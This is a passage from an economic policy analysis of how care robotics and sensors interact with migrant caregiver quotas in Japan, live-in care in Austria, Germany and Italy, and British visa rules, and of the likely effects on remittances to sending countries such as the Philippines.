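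The calculation also does not fully separate domestic from foreign workers. Its figure of 2,098,000 caregivers excludes only those on the Specified Skilled Worker visa, so it includes foreigners who hold the visa for certified care workers. A Filipino caregiver who graduates from a Japanese care college and takes a job would therefore appear to count as an extra domestic recruit, even though she is a migrant.

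Small changes to either deduction make a large difference to the limit:

| Assumptions | Places for migrants |
|---|---|
| The government's figures | 160,700 |
| No labor saving | 207,800 |
| 1% labor saving | about 184,200 |
| 4% labor saving | about 113,500 |
| 8.8% labor saving | about zero |
| 2% labor saving, recruitment of 5,000 a year | about 187,200 |
| 2% labor saving, no growth in recruitment | 212,200 |

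All but the last two rows keep the government's recruitment figure. A saving of 8.8% would be less than half the 20% efficiency gain the health ministry wants by 2040. If officials included that goal in the calculation, the limit would fall to zero long before efficiency had risen by 20%. The assumption could become politically important. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte* that the minister for policy on foreigners, Kimi Onoda, wants lower limits in the long term because AI could take over many tasks.

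### Has the limit kept anyone out?

So far, the limit on Specified Skilled Worker visas for care has been well above the number of migrants who hold one. The government set the first limit at 60,000 caregivers in 2019 and lowered it to 50,900 in 2022 because of the pandemic. Only 28,400 caregivers held the visa at the end of 2023. By March 2026, 74,745 did, filling 59% of the places then available. Subtracting 47,100 caregivers for productivity had therefore not yet denied any migrant a place.

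Japan's limit on visas for care workers could soon stop new arrivals. If the number of visa holders looks likely to exceed the limit, the health minister must ask the justice minister to stop issuing the certificates that new arrivals need. The health minister must make the same request if the sector has found the workers it needs by other means, so the route could also close if machines ended the shortage.

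The government has enforced these limits in the restaurant industry, where it stopped most new admissions in April 2026 as the industry approached its limit of 50,000. Some businesses had to change their hiring plans, according to Japan Today's *Japan plans to add aviation sector to new foreign worker program*, but the government refused to raise the limit because it saw "no major change in economic conditions".

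### The draft of November 2026

To avoid a similar stop in the care sector, officials proposed moving places from the training program to the Specified Skilled Worker visa. 日本時事新聞's *育成就労・特定技能の運用方針改正案、介護の特定技能枠2万人増 建設は除雪従事に条件* (2026) describes the papers that the expert panel received on October 19 and November 13. At the end of June 2026, 79,884 care workers held the visa. Their number was growing faster than officials had expected and could pass the limit of 126,900 in the second half of fiscal 2027.

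| Places for care until March 2029 | January 2026 | November 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Specified Skilled Worker visa | 126,900 | 146,900 |
| Employment for Skill Development | 33,800 | 13,800 |
| Total | 160,700 | 160,700 |

The proposal was still a draft in November, and the government hoped to approve it at a cabinet meeting in December.

Moving 20,000 places probably won't exclude many trainees. The draft allows an average of 6,900 a year over two years, more than the 5,810 first-year trainees in care that the authorities approved under the old program in fiscal 2025. All six employers that officials interviewed preferred the visa, partly because its holders can start work with less preparation. Caregivers may prefer it too, since they can move to another care employer without first waiting two years.

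The official forecast implies slightly faster growth than in the year to March 2026, when the number of visa holders rose by about 2,200 a month. At that pace, the number would pass 126,900 in April 2028, just after fiscal 2027 ends, and the proposed limit of 146,900 in January 2029, shortly before the current period ends. But growth slowed to about 1,700 a month between March and June 2026, and at that pace the number would stay below the proposed limit throughout the period.

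Departures will also increase. The 28,400 caregivers who held the visa at the end of 2023 will reach their five-year limit by the end of 2028, unless they leave Japan, change visa or get an extension before then. Each one who passes the national examination can free a place under the quota without leaving care work. Better language teaching could help more of them pass and so make room for new visa holders, as a higher quota would.

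If the number of migrants reaches the limit, the productivity deduction will prevent employers from hiring migrants they want and could otherwise have hired. Officials based that deduction on an assumed saving that nobody had measured. The draft keeps the total at 160,700, which delays this problem but does not correct the assumption.

### Rules that bring machines and migrants together

Some Japanese rules make technology a complement to migrant caregivers. In April 2025, the government allowed people on the Specified Skilled Worker visa to provide care in clients' homes, according to the Immigration Services Agency. These workers must have basic training and experience in care, and a supervisor or similar colleague must go with them at first. Employers must also prepare for emergencies during visits, in part by using information technology. A phone app or video link to the office can therefore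 help create a job for a migrant who could not legally visit clients without such support.

Wage supplements are similarly tied to the training program. An employer that wants to keep trainees from changing employers for more than a year must meet conditions that include qualifying for the supplement. In return for the restriction, it must offer somewhat better pay and draw up a career plan for each trainee.

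Another rule could lower the number of migrants a home may hire after it installs machines. A home may not employ more caregivers on the Specified Skilled Worker visa than it has full-time Japanese care staff, and some long-term foreign staff count as Japanese for this purpose. Suppose a home has 20 full-time staff who count toward the limit and installs machines that let it replace four of them with part-timers, the kind of change that Eggleston and colleagues found in homes with robots. Its maximum number of caregivers on the visa would fall from 20 to 16, even if it needed as many workers as before. Few homes are likely to be close to this maximum, but those that depend most on migrants would reach it first.

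## Europe: live-in caregivers, recruited staff and care technology

Japan estimates how many workers machines will save and admits fewer migrants as a result, but no European government appears to do the same. The effect of automation on migrant caregivers in Europe depends more on who employs them. In Italy, Austria and Germany, hundreds of thousands work in private households, which gain little when a machine saves an hour of a caregiver's time. British care companies and German nursing homes recruit migrants to work shifts, and a machine could in principle remove the need for a shift. There is no sign so far that machines have reduced the number of migrants in either kind of job, though hardly anyone has studied this.

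### Who the live-in caregivers are, and who pays them

Italy had 817,403 registered domestic workers in 2024, and 68.6% of them were foreigners, according to Prima Pagina News' *Dati Inps* (2025). Eastern Europe is the largest region of origin. About 413,000 of the registered workers were caregivers, who outnumbered housekeepers for the first time that year, according to ANSA's *Assindatcolf, più badanti che colf, aumentano irregolari* (2025). Welforum's *Badanti in Italia* estimates that only about 40% of home caregivers are registered, which would put the total at just over a million. These figures include caregivers who go home at night, so the number who live in is smaller.

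The number of registered domestic workers in Italy fell by 16% between 2021 and 2024. Bellezza (2026) reports in *Lavoro domestico, i numeri del welfare nascosto che la politica non vuole* that it fell again in 2025, to about 800,000. Automation is an unlikely cause. Lockdown rules and an amnesty had raised registrations in 2020 and 2021, and the 2024 number was only about 5% below the 865,000 registered in 2019. Some workers may have kept their jobs without a contract, since Bellezza estimates that about half of all domestic work is irregular. Welforum also blames low immigration. Italy planned to admit 9,500 care workers a year from outside the EU between 2023 and 2025, less than 1% of its estimated number of home caregivers.

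Austria legalized live-in care in 2007, and its figures are much better. About 30,000 families use it, and just under 57,000 self-employed caregivers hold a license for it, according to Caritas, Hilfswerk und Malteser Care's *24-Stunden-Betreuung* (2026). Most come from Eastern and Southeastern Europe. They usually work in pairs, taking turns living with the client for two or three weeks and then going home. Families may also employ caregivers (Sozialministerium, *24 Hour Care*), but Hilfswerk (2021) says this option has little practical relevance.

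Germany has no comparable register. The German branch of Caritas cites estimates of 300,000 to 600,000 live-in caregivers, from Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and elsewhere. Some work for companies in their home countries that post them to Germany, some are self-employed, and many have no proper contract.

In all three countries, cash benefits help families pay. Italy's attendance allowance was about €540 a month in 2025. It doesn't depend on income, and the state doesn't check how people spend it. Germany's long-term care insurance pays between €347 and €990 a month, depending on need, to people who arrange their own care. Austria pays a care allowance as well as a subsidy specifically for live-in care. The Austrian branch of Caritas (2025) gives an example of what this means for a family with a client at the fifth of seven care levels:

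| Monthly cost of live-in care in Austria | Euros |
|---|---|
| Caregivers' pay, at €95 a day | 2,850 |
| Caregivers' travel | 300 |
| Agency fee | 333 |
| Total | 3,483 |
| Live-in care subsidy | −800 |
| Care allowance | −1,175 |
| Left for the family to pay | 1,508 |

A caregiver who is paid €95 a day to be available around the clock earns about €4 an hour. A machine that replaces some of those hours saves money only if it costs less than about €4 for each hour it replaces.

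### The German ruling on standby hours

In its *Urteil vom 24. Juni 2021* (2021), Germany's Federal Labor Court held that foreign caregivers posted to private homes are entitled to the minimum wage for standby as well as for full work. In law, at least, this made having a caregiver present around the clock much more expensive. The case concerned a Bulgarian woman whom a Bulgarian company had posted to Berlin to look after a 90-year-old. Her contract specified 30 hours a week, but she said she had been working or on standby around the clock. The court sent the case back to a lower court to establish her hours.

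Standby can mean having to live in the client's home and work at any hour if needed, according to the court's press release, *Gesetzlicher Mindestlohn für entsandte ausländische Betreuungskräfte in Privathaushalten* (2021). During on-call time, by contrast, workers can choose where to be as long as their employer can reach them. Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Mindestlohn für entsandte ausländische Betreuungskräfte in Privathaushalten* (2021) also distinguishes standby from a third category, in which the worker has quiet spells but must stay awake and alert.

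How much a bed sensor is worth depends largely on these distinctions. If a caregiver has to listen for her client eight hours a night, 30 nights of standby cost €3,336 at Germany's 2026 minimum wage of €13.90 an hour. A sensor that wakes her when the client gets up would let her sleep better, but she would still have to be in the house and respond, so the family would presumably still owe her for standby. To save that money, the family would need someone else to answer the alarm, such as a local service with a key.

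Under German law, working time including standby may not average more than eight hours a day in a six-day week, according to Pflegewegweiser NRW's consumer advice page *Urteil des Bundesarbeitsgerichts zur „24-Stunden“-Betreuung*, which says the Federal Labor Court's ruling only clarified existing law. A week has 168 hours, so lawful round-the-clock presence would require 3.5 caregivers working 48 hours each. If a sensor and an outside service covered eight hours a night, the remaining 112 hours would require about 2.3 caregivers. This would reduce the labor needed by a third, far more than any nursing home could save with the same sensor.

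But most families don't have three and a half caregivers. According to Faire Mobilität (2021), an advice service linked to German trade unions, employers break the minimum wage rule hundreds of thousands of times a day, and politicians have long tolerated this because it saves the state money. A family that pays one woman a flat monthly sum to be there all night saves no money if a machine lets her sleep. Better enforcement would therefore give families a stronger reason to buy technology. It would also make live-in care unaffordable for many, and some would turn to relatives or nursing homes instead.

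### Presence, housework and body care

A live-in caregiver provides at least three services: being present in the home, running the household, and washing, dressing and lifting the client. A sensor can take over some of the watching, but it can't cook lunch or change a diaper. Because the family pays one price for all of this work, automating part of it doesn't eliminate the caregiver's job.

In its Austrian price list, Caritas recommends paying at least €10 a day extra if the caregiver can't take a break during the day. A sensor that let her go out for two hours might save the family that surcharge, but this is only about €300 a month, and the family would still pay the basic €95 a day.

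The larger threat to her job is that a sensor could make it safe for the client to live alone between visits. The Austrian family above pays €2,683 a month after the subsidy (it gets the care allowance either way). If a sensor with a response service cost €100 a month and a visiting aide cost the family €35 an hour, the same money would cover the sensor and about 74 hours of visits, or nearly two and a half hours a day. That could be enough for someone who needs help getting up, eating lunch and going to bed, but not for someone with severe needs by the OECD's definition, who requires about 179 hours a month.

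The price of visits in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Austrian public authorities subsidize visiting services and charge people with lower incomes less. At €15 an hour, the same family could afford 172 hours of visits, and almost anyone who could safely be alone at night might switch. Cheaper home visits could therefore do more than better sensors to reduce the demand for live-in caregivers. The work would then pass to visiting aides, who in Austria are mostly Austrians or people who live there permanently, so many of the women who now commute from Romania or Slovakia would lose their income.

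### Is anyone switching?

No study appears to have followed families with live-in caregivers after they installed sensors. The closest evidence on sensors in ordinary homes comes from England, where *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025) evaluated their use by three local authorities. The sensors track a person's daily routine so that staff can step in early, for example when someone stops using the kitchen. Earlier evidence on whether they work came only from feasibility pilots. RAND's *Home sensor technology in social care reform* (2026) still describes large-scale use as a goal. Neither publication covers live-in care. Sensors that detect problems earlier may well lead to more visits.

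The number of licensed live-in caregivers in Austria has declined slowly. Hilfswerk counted 61,989 licenses in December 2021, and MigraCare (2024) put the number at nearly 60,000 in its survey of these workers. The latest figure is just under 57,000, about 8% below the 2021 count. Licenses don't measure jobs, however, and the number of families using live-in care doesn't seem to have fallen as much.

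If families are giving up live-in care, they are probably replacing it with nursing homes rather than with sensors and short visits. Caritas, Hilfswerk and Malteser Care say this is the shift that matters, and they blame public funding for it. The state stopped drawing on nursing home residents' assets in 2018, which made nursing homes cheaper for families. Meanwhile, inflation eroded the subsidy for live-in care, which stayed at €550 a month from 2007 to 2022. It is now €800, but would be about €890 if it had kept up with prices since 2007. The income limit for the subsidy is still €2,500, as it was in 2007, and would be about €4,055 if adjusted for inflation. In 2024, public authorities spent about €2.5 billion on nursing homes and €193 million on live-in care, according to the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO).

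The three charities calculate that moving every live-in client to a nursing home would cost the public €890 million more a year and require more than 15,000 additional staff. They arrange live-in care and want a larger subsidy, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The cost is still plausible, because they put net public spending at €38,728 a year for someone in a nursing home and €9,980 for someone with live-in care, a difference of €862 million a year for 30,000 people.

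Two live-in caregivers take turns looking after each client, so about 28,500 are in Austrian homes at any one time. Nursing homes could apparently look after the same clients with a little over half as many employees, because one person can watch a whole corridor at night and one kitchen can feed everybody. Moving clients into nursing homes would save more labor than any care machine on sale. But most old people don't want to move. More than 80% of Austrians hope to live at home for as long as possible, according to the charities, and live-in caregivers have jobs largely because families are willing to pay for that.

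### Britain opens and closes a visa route

After leaving the EU, Britain admitted few people for care work until February 2022, when the government made care workers eligible for the Health and Care Worker visa. Long-term work visas for care workers and senior care workers rose from 12,300 in the year to June 2022 to 77,700 in the year to June 2023, according to the Migration Observatory's *Visas for care workers have driven increase in work migration*.

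The UK government ended overseas recruitment for care jobs in July 2025, but visa applications had already fallen sharply. Monthly applications for all Health and Care Worker visas peaked at 18,300 in August 2023 and fell to 2,400 by March 2024, as officials examined employers more closely (Home Office, *Monthly entry clearance visa applications, October 2025*, 2025). Visas for personal care jobs fell from 107,772 in 2023 to 344 in the year to June 2026 (Home Office, *Why do people come to the UK?*, 2026).

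This comes close to an experiment. English care providers that lost access to 100,000 recruits a year should either have bought machines or had more vacancies. In fact, vacancies fell:

| Adult social care in England | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New international recruits | 105,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Vacancies | not given | 111,000 | 96,000 |
| Vacancy rate | not given | 7% | 6.2% |

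The first two columns come from *From Crisis to Chronic Shortage* (2026) and the last from Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade*. Filled posts also grew by 22,000 in 2025/26, so vacancies did not fall merely because providers shrank.

Other migrants filled the gap, while British workers held 40,000 fewer posts that year. In its statement *Social care’s improving workforce figures mask a growing concern with no plan*, the care providers' association Care England estimates that only 1,500 of the new international recruits in 2025/26 came through the care visa. The other 95% were in Britain on dependent, family and student visas. By subtraction, workers of other nationalities must have held about 62,000 more posts than the year before. That is twice the number of new international recruits, so some of these workers had probably been in the country for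 longer.

The closure therefore shows little about whether machines can replace migrants, since employers found other migrants. Someone who looked only at care visas would wrongly conclude that migrant recruitment had practically stopped, and might credit sensors or software for the lower vacancy rate.

This supply may not last. Britain now admits fewer dependents of care workers and students than in 2023, so fewer people will be available for care work. For now, more of those who came earlier are staying. Extensions of Health and Care Worker visas, including those for family members and medical staff, rose by 19% to 336,215 in the year to June 2026. In November 2026, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, dropped a plan to make migrant care workers wait 15 years for permanent settlement, according to Politics Home's *Home Secretary Drops Plan For Migrant Care Workers To Wait 15 Years* (2026).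 A shorter wait makes staying in Britain more attractive, but settled caregivers are free to leave care for better-paid jobs.

Britain also had migrant caregivers without work while employers had vacancies, so employers could fill some of them without automation or new recruitment from abroad. Some of these caregivers had lost their jobs with the employers that sponsored their visas. The Welsh government set up a service to match such workers with new employers, and the Scottish government put £500,000 into helping them, according to Senedd Research's *Vacancies and visas*.

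### Technology in English care

The British government's main survey of care technology dates from February and March 2025, a few months before overseas recruitment ended. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 43% of the 1,085 providers that responded used monitoring equipment with sensors, and 27% used no technology in giving care. The department expects to repeat the survey every year, so the next results could show whether providers bought more technology after overseas recruitment ended, but they will be hard to interpret because the survey is voluntary and doesn't distinguish between a single care home and a company with fifty homes.

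Digital care records have spread fastest, from 41% of registered providers in December 2021 to 80% in July 2025. These were also the years when providers recruited the most migrants. The government supported both, through a program to digitize care and new visas, so their growth over the same period doesn't show that they are complements.

When asked what would hold them back over the next five years, 73% of providers named the cost of setting up technology, 70% the cost of licenses, and 52% the cost of training staff and high staff turnover. This suggests that a shortage of workers can slow automation. A home that loses a third of its caregivers every year has to train their replacements to use the sensor system, which takes up some of the hours the system saves.

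The shortage is also worse in home care, where machines are less useful, than in residential care. Care England puts the vacancy rate at about 9.1% in home care and under 4% in residential care. In the technology survey, two-thirds of the smallest providers were home care agencies, and only 20% of the smallest providers used sensors, compared with 57% of the largest.

Even widespread adoption would not have made up for the lost recruits. The middle estimate for a well-equipped nursing home is a saving of 4% of staff hours. If every provider in England saved that much, the total would equal about 64,000 of the country's roughly 1.6 million filled care posts, or 60% of the number of recruits who arrived in 2023/24 alone. The real figure would be lower because much of the work takes place in people's own homes.

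### German nursing homes

German nursing homes also recruit abroad, partly through government agreements. Under the Triple Win program, Germany's employment agency and its development agency GIZ select trained nurses in countries such as the Philippines, Tunisia and Indonesia and teach them German before they travel. Many then work as assistants until the authorities recognize their diplomas. Machines that lift residents would probably affect these nurses less than a change in the recognition process, because the work they are waiting to do (giving medicines, dressing wounds, planning care) is harder to automate than lifting.

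Germany's long-term care insurance has also subsidized digital and technical equipment that relieves care staff since 2019, and will do so until 2030. It pays up to 40% of the cost, to a maximum of €12,000 for each nursing home or home care service. To get the full amount, a provider must spend €30,000, or €375 per resident in a home with 80 residents. That could pay for records software or many bed sensors, but hardly for a ceiling hoist in every room. Because the aim is to relieve staff, a home can qualify with equipment that doesn't change its staffing.

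This subsidy for machines goes to care companies and not to private households, although the insurance does contribute to emergency call systems for households. Germany's cash benefit helps families pay for a caregiver. A migrant who works in a nursing home is more likely to have her tasks automated than one who lives with a client, even though the live-in caregiver spends far more of her time on the kind of monitoring that sensors do well.

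### Nordic home care

In Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland, public authorities pay for most care out of taxes and often employ the caregivers. An authority that buys a camera therefore also saves money on night patrols. An Austrian family with a live-in caregiver would not save money this way, because it does not pay for night patrols.

Much of the time that technology saves in Nordic home care is driving time. Suppose a night patrol drives ten minutes to check on a sleeping woman for two minutes, three times a night. Checking by camera would cut the total from 36 minutes to six. Medication dispensers save time in a similar way. Someone who needs pills twice a day gets 28 visits in two weeks, which take seven hours if each lasts 15 minutes including the drive. A nurse might refill a dispenser for the same two weeks in half an hour. A ceiling hoist that lets one caregiver do a two-person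 lift also saves the second caregiver's journey, so it can save more time in home care than in a nursing home.

These invented examples show the most an authority could hope for. The patrol still needs someone on duty in case the woman falls, and one fewer stop saves wages only when the authority can cancel a whole route. A caregiver who visits to hand over pills can also notice that the client hasn't eaten. And the work may move to someone else, as in the Finnish assisted living units that relied on pharmacies to pack each resident's medicines.

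No Nordic evaluation appears to have recorded whether migrants' share of the staff changed after such technology arrived. Sweden has both many night cameras and many foreign-born care workers, but that doesn't show how the cameras affect demand for migrants. If cameras replace night patrols, migrants could lose more hours than their colleagues because they work more nights.

| Place | Main migrant role | Technology with public funding | Observed effect on staffing |
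|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Home caregivers, many of them unregistered | Cash allowance that families may spend as they like | None measured |
| Austria | Self-employed live-in caregivers | Cash allowance, plus a subsidy for live-in care | None measured; licenses down 8% since 2021, probably for other reasons |
| Germany | Live-in caregivers; nurses and assistants in care homes | Equipment for care companies, up to €12,000 each | None measured |
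| England | Care workers in homes and home care | Digital care records | None measured; filled posts up 1.4% in 2025/26 |
| Nordic countries | Aides and nurses, mostly in public services | Night cameras, medication dispensers, hoists | Finland: some medicine work moved to pharmacies; effect on migrants not measured |

### What the EU does

The EU affects migrant care mainly through free movement. A Romanian caregiver needs no visa to work in Vienna, so Austria can't set a quota for her as Japan could. If demand for caregivers from inside the EU falls, they therefore lose jobs directly, instead of vacancies falling first. Their number can also fall as wages rise in Romania and Bulgaria, because fewer people there will want to spend half the year living in someone else's home. Families in Austria and Germany may then have to recruit from countries further east, whose citizens need visas.

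EU policy on care itself is mostly advice. The European Commission presented its European Care Strategy in September 2022, and national governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on long-term care that December. Under it, governments should improve pay and conditions, regulate live-in care properly, consider legal routes for care workers from outside the EU and make more use of digital technology. The recommendation sets no target for how many hours machines should save and doesn't treat technology as a reason to admit fewer migrants.

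The EU's binding rules deal with the technology. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a nursing home may not use AI cameras to judge whether a caregiver looks bored or impatient. A new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers safety systems whose behavior changes as they learn, which could include those in robots that lift people. Both laws may delay some devices, though the Machinery Regulation could also make homes more willing to trust them. Neither law changes the price of a live-in caregiver. Governments influence that price through cash benefits and how strictly they enforce the law on standby hours.

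## What automation could do to remittances

Remittances are money that migrants send to people in their countries of origin. If machines reduce the number of care jobs open to migrants, the lost remittances would barely show in those countries' national figures, but the loss could be severe for families and provinces that depend on the jobs. Nobody seems to have measured how care automation affects remittances. The best evidence comes from earlier shocks to Filipino migration, especially Japan's sudden decision in 2005 to stop admitting most nightclub entertainers.

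### From a care job to a school fee

Suppose a caregiver in Japan earns ¥230,000 a month and spends ¥45,000 on tax and insurance, ¥35,000 on rent and ¥50,000 on living costs, which leaves ¥100,000. If she borrowed $6,000 (¥900,000 at ¥150 to the dollar) to get the job, repaying it over two years costs another ¥37,500 a month before interest. She can send her family ¥62,500 a month for the first two years and ¥100,000 for the next three, an average of ¥85,000 over the five years her visa normally allows.

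Remittance statistics may overstate how much money a migrant caregiver's family receives. If she owes money to a lender at home, her repayments also cross the border, but her family never gets to spend them.

Remittances matter a great deal to migrants' families. Yang (2008), in *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment*, found that they made up 40% of income on average in 1,646 Philippine households with a member working abroad. In Bangladesh, according to the World Bank, money from low-skilled migrants doubles their families' income. The benefits also extend beyond the immediate family, since by one estimate from Philippine surveys, about four households receive money for every migrant who leaves.

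### How much money care workers send

Migrants worldwide were expected to send $905 billion in 2024, including $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries, according to IOM's *World Migration Report 2026*. In both 2023 and 2024, developing countries received more from remittances than from foreign aid and net foreign direct investment combined, according to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025).

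The most recent figures are from the Philippines, where personal remittances, which include goods as well as money, reached $39.62 billion in 2025 (Daily Guardian, *Philippine remittances hit record USD 3.52B in December*). Cash sent through banks made up $35.63 billion of that, or 7.3% of GDP (SunStar, *Cash remittances reach $35.6B in 2025*). In the first nine months of 2026, personal remittances were $29.65 billion, 2.3% more than a year earlier (Magsaysay, 2026, *OFW remittances reach $3.2 billion as holiday season nears*).

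Among other countries that send workers abroad, Indonesia and Vietnam each received about $14 billion in remittances in 2023, Nepal received about $11 billion (around a quarter of its GDP), and Romania received roughly $10 billion.

None of these totals shows how much came from care workers. The Philippine central bank reports money from sailors and land-based workers separately, but it doesn't distinguish caregivers from other land-based workers. Its breakdown by country is unreliable because many transfers pass through American banks. Money that a caregiver earned in Taiwan or Israel can therefore appear to come from the United States.

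Judging by the number of migrants instead, elder care could have accounted for anywhere from a few percent to about a third of the Filipinos who left on new work contracts in 2004. According to *Banned from the Band* (Theoharides, 2015), 7.2% of them were caregivers, 22.6% were domestic helpers and 4.4% were medical workers. The range is wide because some domestic helpers look after old people, as Leizle Menez did in Singapore, while some caregivers look after children. Elder care's share of remittances could be different again, because domestic helpers earned much less than other contract workers and the count leaves out nurses who emigrated for good.

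Europe's data are no better. The roughly 28,500 live-in caregivers working in Austria at any one time would together earn about €990 million a year before tax and insurance if all were paid the €95 a day in Caritas's example. Most of this money probably goes to Romania, Slovakia and the caregivers' other home countries. But nearly all of these caregivers are self-employed, so national accounts may record their pay as the sale of a service rather than as a remittance. Cash they carry home may not be recorded at all.

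### What Japan's care workers might send

At the end of June 2026, 79,884 care workers held Japan's Specified Skilled Worker visa. If each sends home ¥85,000 a month, as in the example above, that is about $6,800 a year per person and $543 million in total. The ¥85,000 is an assumption, not a survey average, so the table also shows a lower and a higher amount. The last row shows an upper limit, which assumes that migrants send home all of the ¥340,000 a month that full-time care workers in Japan earn on average.

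| Sent home per caregiver each month | Total per year | Compared with inflows to Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam | Loss from 10% fewer places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥50,000 | $320 million | 0.5% | $32 million |
| ¥85,000 | $543 million | 0.8% | $54 million |
| ¥120,000 | $767 million | 1.1% | $77 million |
| ¥340,000 | $2.2 billion | 3.2% | $217 million |

Those three countries supply over 60% of Japan's foreign care workers, according to Japan's health ministry, and together receive about $68 billion a year in remittances. The table compares that sum with the money sent home by all 79,884 caregivers, including those from Nepal, Myanmar and elsewhere, so it overstates how much the three countries depend on Japanese care jobs.

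Even so, a loss of $54 million would be tiny nationally, about half of what Filipinos abroad send home through banks in a day. The Philippines' personal remittances grew by $680 million in the first nine months of 2026, which is more than all the caregivers on this visa would send in a year under the middle assumption.

Smaller economies are more exposed. Every 10,000 caregivers in Japan would send home about $68 million a year, which is 0.2% of the Philippines' remittance inflows and 0.6% of Nepal's. Even 0.6% is small, so a country would need far more of its workers in elder care, and in several destination countries at once, before automation could noticeably affect its balance of payments.

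The United States began taxing some remittances at 1% at the start of 2026 (Bloomberg, *Rush Ahead of Trump Tax Boosts Philippine Remittances to Record*, 2026). Such a tax would cost a family that receives $6,800 a year $68, while losing the caregiver's job abroad would cost it the whole $6,800, less whatever the caregiver could earn at home.

### Fewer new jobs or lost jobs

The number of caregivers on Japan's care visa is still growing, so machines are more likely to slow recruitment than to make current caregivers leave. Suppose the number would rise by 20,000 a year without machines, close to the recent pace, but by only 16,000 with them because care homes would recruit less. After three years, there would be 127,884 caregivers instead of 139,884. They would send home about $870 million a year, far more than today but $82 million less than the larger group would have sent.

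Over the three years, the shortfall adds up to about $163 million. An immediate 10% cut in today's workforce, with no growth either way, would reduce remittances by almost exactly the same amount over the same period. But the first loss does not appear in the remittance data, which show a healthy increase. It falls on the women who would have gone to Japan in 2028, most of whom don't know they are affected.

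Layoffs would probably do more harm than reduced recruitment, even if remittances fell by the same amount. A caregiver who loses her job and visa after six months still owes ¥675,000 of her ¥900,000 loan. If she can earn $400 a month at home, the debt equals more than 11 months' pay. Someone who was never recruited has no such debt, unless she has already paid for language classes.

A quota could cause a larger loss than the machines. When setting Japan's limit on migrant care workers, officials subtracted 47,100 places for expected productivity gains. If the limit ever stops employers from hiring, those missing places could cost migrants' families up to $320 million a year.

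All of this assumes that machines reduce demand for migrants. If they raised it instead, the same arithmetic would give a gain.

### When Japan stopped admitting entertainers

In 2004, "overseas performing artists" were the largest group of Filipinos leaving on new work contracts. Nearly all of them went to Japan, mostly to work as hostesses in nightclubs. After American reports described them as victims of trafficking, Japan began to require two years of training or education in performance. The number who went fell from 71,108 in 2004 to under 7,000 in 2006 and 925 in 2011.

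Theoharides compared 77 Philippine provinces before and after the restriction. Some had long sent many entertainers and others hardly any, because women tended to follow neighbors and use the same recruiters. If the restriction mattered, the provinces that had sent more entertainers should have suffered more.

The number of people leaving on new contracts fell by 167 more a year in a province at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. Of those 167 people, 127 were entertainers, and the other 40 would have left for other jobs, such as domestic helper, carpenter or caregiver. Recruiters may have closed offices that also filled these jobs, and families that lost an entertainer's income may no longer have been able to pay another member's fees.

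The number of 5- to 12-year-olds who worked at least an hour a week also rose by 2.1% more in the province that had sent more entertainers. That is about 105 more working children, or roughly two for every three migrants who no longer left. More women looked for work without finding it, and more people took seasonal or casual jobs.

These estimates come from the 2015 draft. The published version, *The unintended consequences of migration policy on origin-country labor market decisions* (Theoharides 2020), reports the same pattern and also finds that income declined.

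The evidence that other migrants lost out is weaker than the main result. Without Manila's four districts, the draft's estimate for total migration falls by more than half and could be due to chance, and there is no longer any sign of a loss beyond the entertainers. The draft also reports that almost 24 people joined the labor force for each migrant who stayed home, which looks wrong because the size of an average province implies about six.

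Care automation would be milder than this shock in most respects. Japan closed the entertainers' route almost completely within two years, whereas current care machines save a few percent of working hours. Entertainers earned $1,857 a month, about 21 times the average Philippine wage, so each lost job meant a large loss of income. They also averaged 9.4 years of schooling, against 13.3 for other Filipino migrants, which made it hard for them to qualify for other jobs abroad. Caregivers may find it easier to qualify.

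The geographical part of the analogy probably holds. Caregivers also hear about jobs from neighbors and go through particular recruiters and language schools, so a 10% fall in the number of places could reduce departures from one province by 2% and end recruitment in another.

### Fewer jobs or lower pay

Lower demand for caregivers could reduce remittances by cutting both jobs and pay. Past experience suggests that the loss of jobs would matter more. McKenzie, Theoharides and Yang (2014), in *Distortions in the International Migrant Labor Market*, tracked departures from the Philippines as economies abroad grew or shrank. The number of migrants changed substantially, with no detectable change in their wages. Minimum wages for migrants could explain this, since they keep pay from falling when demand drops.

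Yang's study of exchange rates suggests what families would do if pay did fall. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the US and Hong Kong dollars and the Saudi riyal rose by about 50% against the Philippine peso, the yen rose by 32%, and the Malaysian and South Korean currencies fell slightly. A family with a daughter in Hong Kong therefore became much better off than one with a daughter in Malaysia, for reasons unrelated to either family.

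For every 10% that a migrant's currency gained, her family received about 6% more pesos. The family's spending on education rose by about 5.5%. The share of children aged 10 to 17 who were in school rose by about one percentage point, and children worked less. Everyday consumption did not clearly change, so families seem to have invested the extra money.

Applied in reverse, these results imply that a 10% cut in a caregiver's pay would reduce remittances by 6%. A family that gets 40% of its income from abroad would lose 2.4% of its income, and about one child in a hundred might lose a place in school as a result. The migrant would absorb part of the cut herself, just as migrants sent home somewhat less foreign money when the currency they earned rose in value.

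But almost all the families Yang studied gained from changes in exchange rates, and only the size of the gain varied. A family may react differently to a loss, particularly if it has already promised to pay for a child's education. Exchange rates also change the value of savings held abroad, while a change in wages does not. And losing a job is a far larger shock than any in the study.

With the elasticity that Yang found, a 17% fall in the yen would reduce the money families receive by the same amount as automation that cut the number of caregivers by 10%. Currencies can move that far in a year or two.

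### Training for jobs abroad

Evidence on nurses suggests that a fall in foreign demand could leave sending countries with fewer caregivers of their own. Abarcar and Theoharides (2021), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, studied the effects of a large increase in US visas for foreign nurses from 2000 and an abrupt cut in 2007. They compared provinces that had sent many nurses to America in 1990 with provinces that had sent few.

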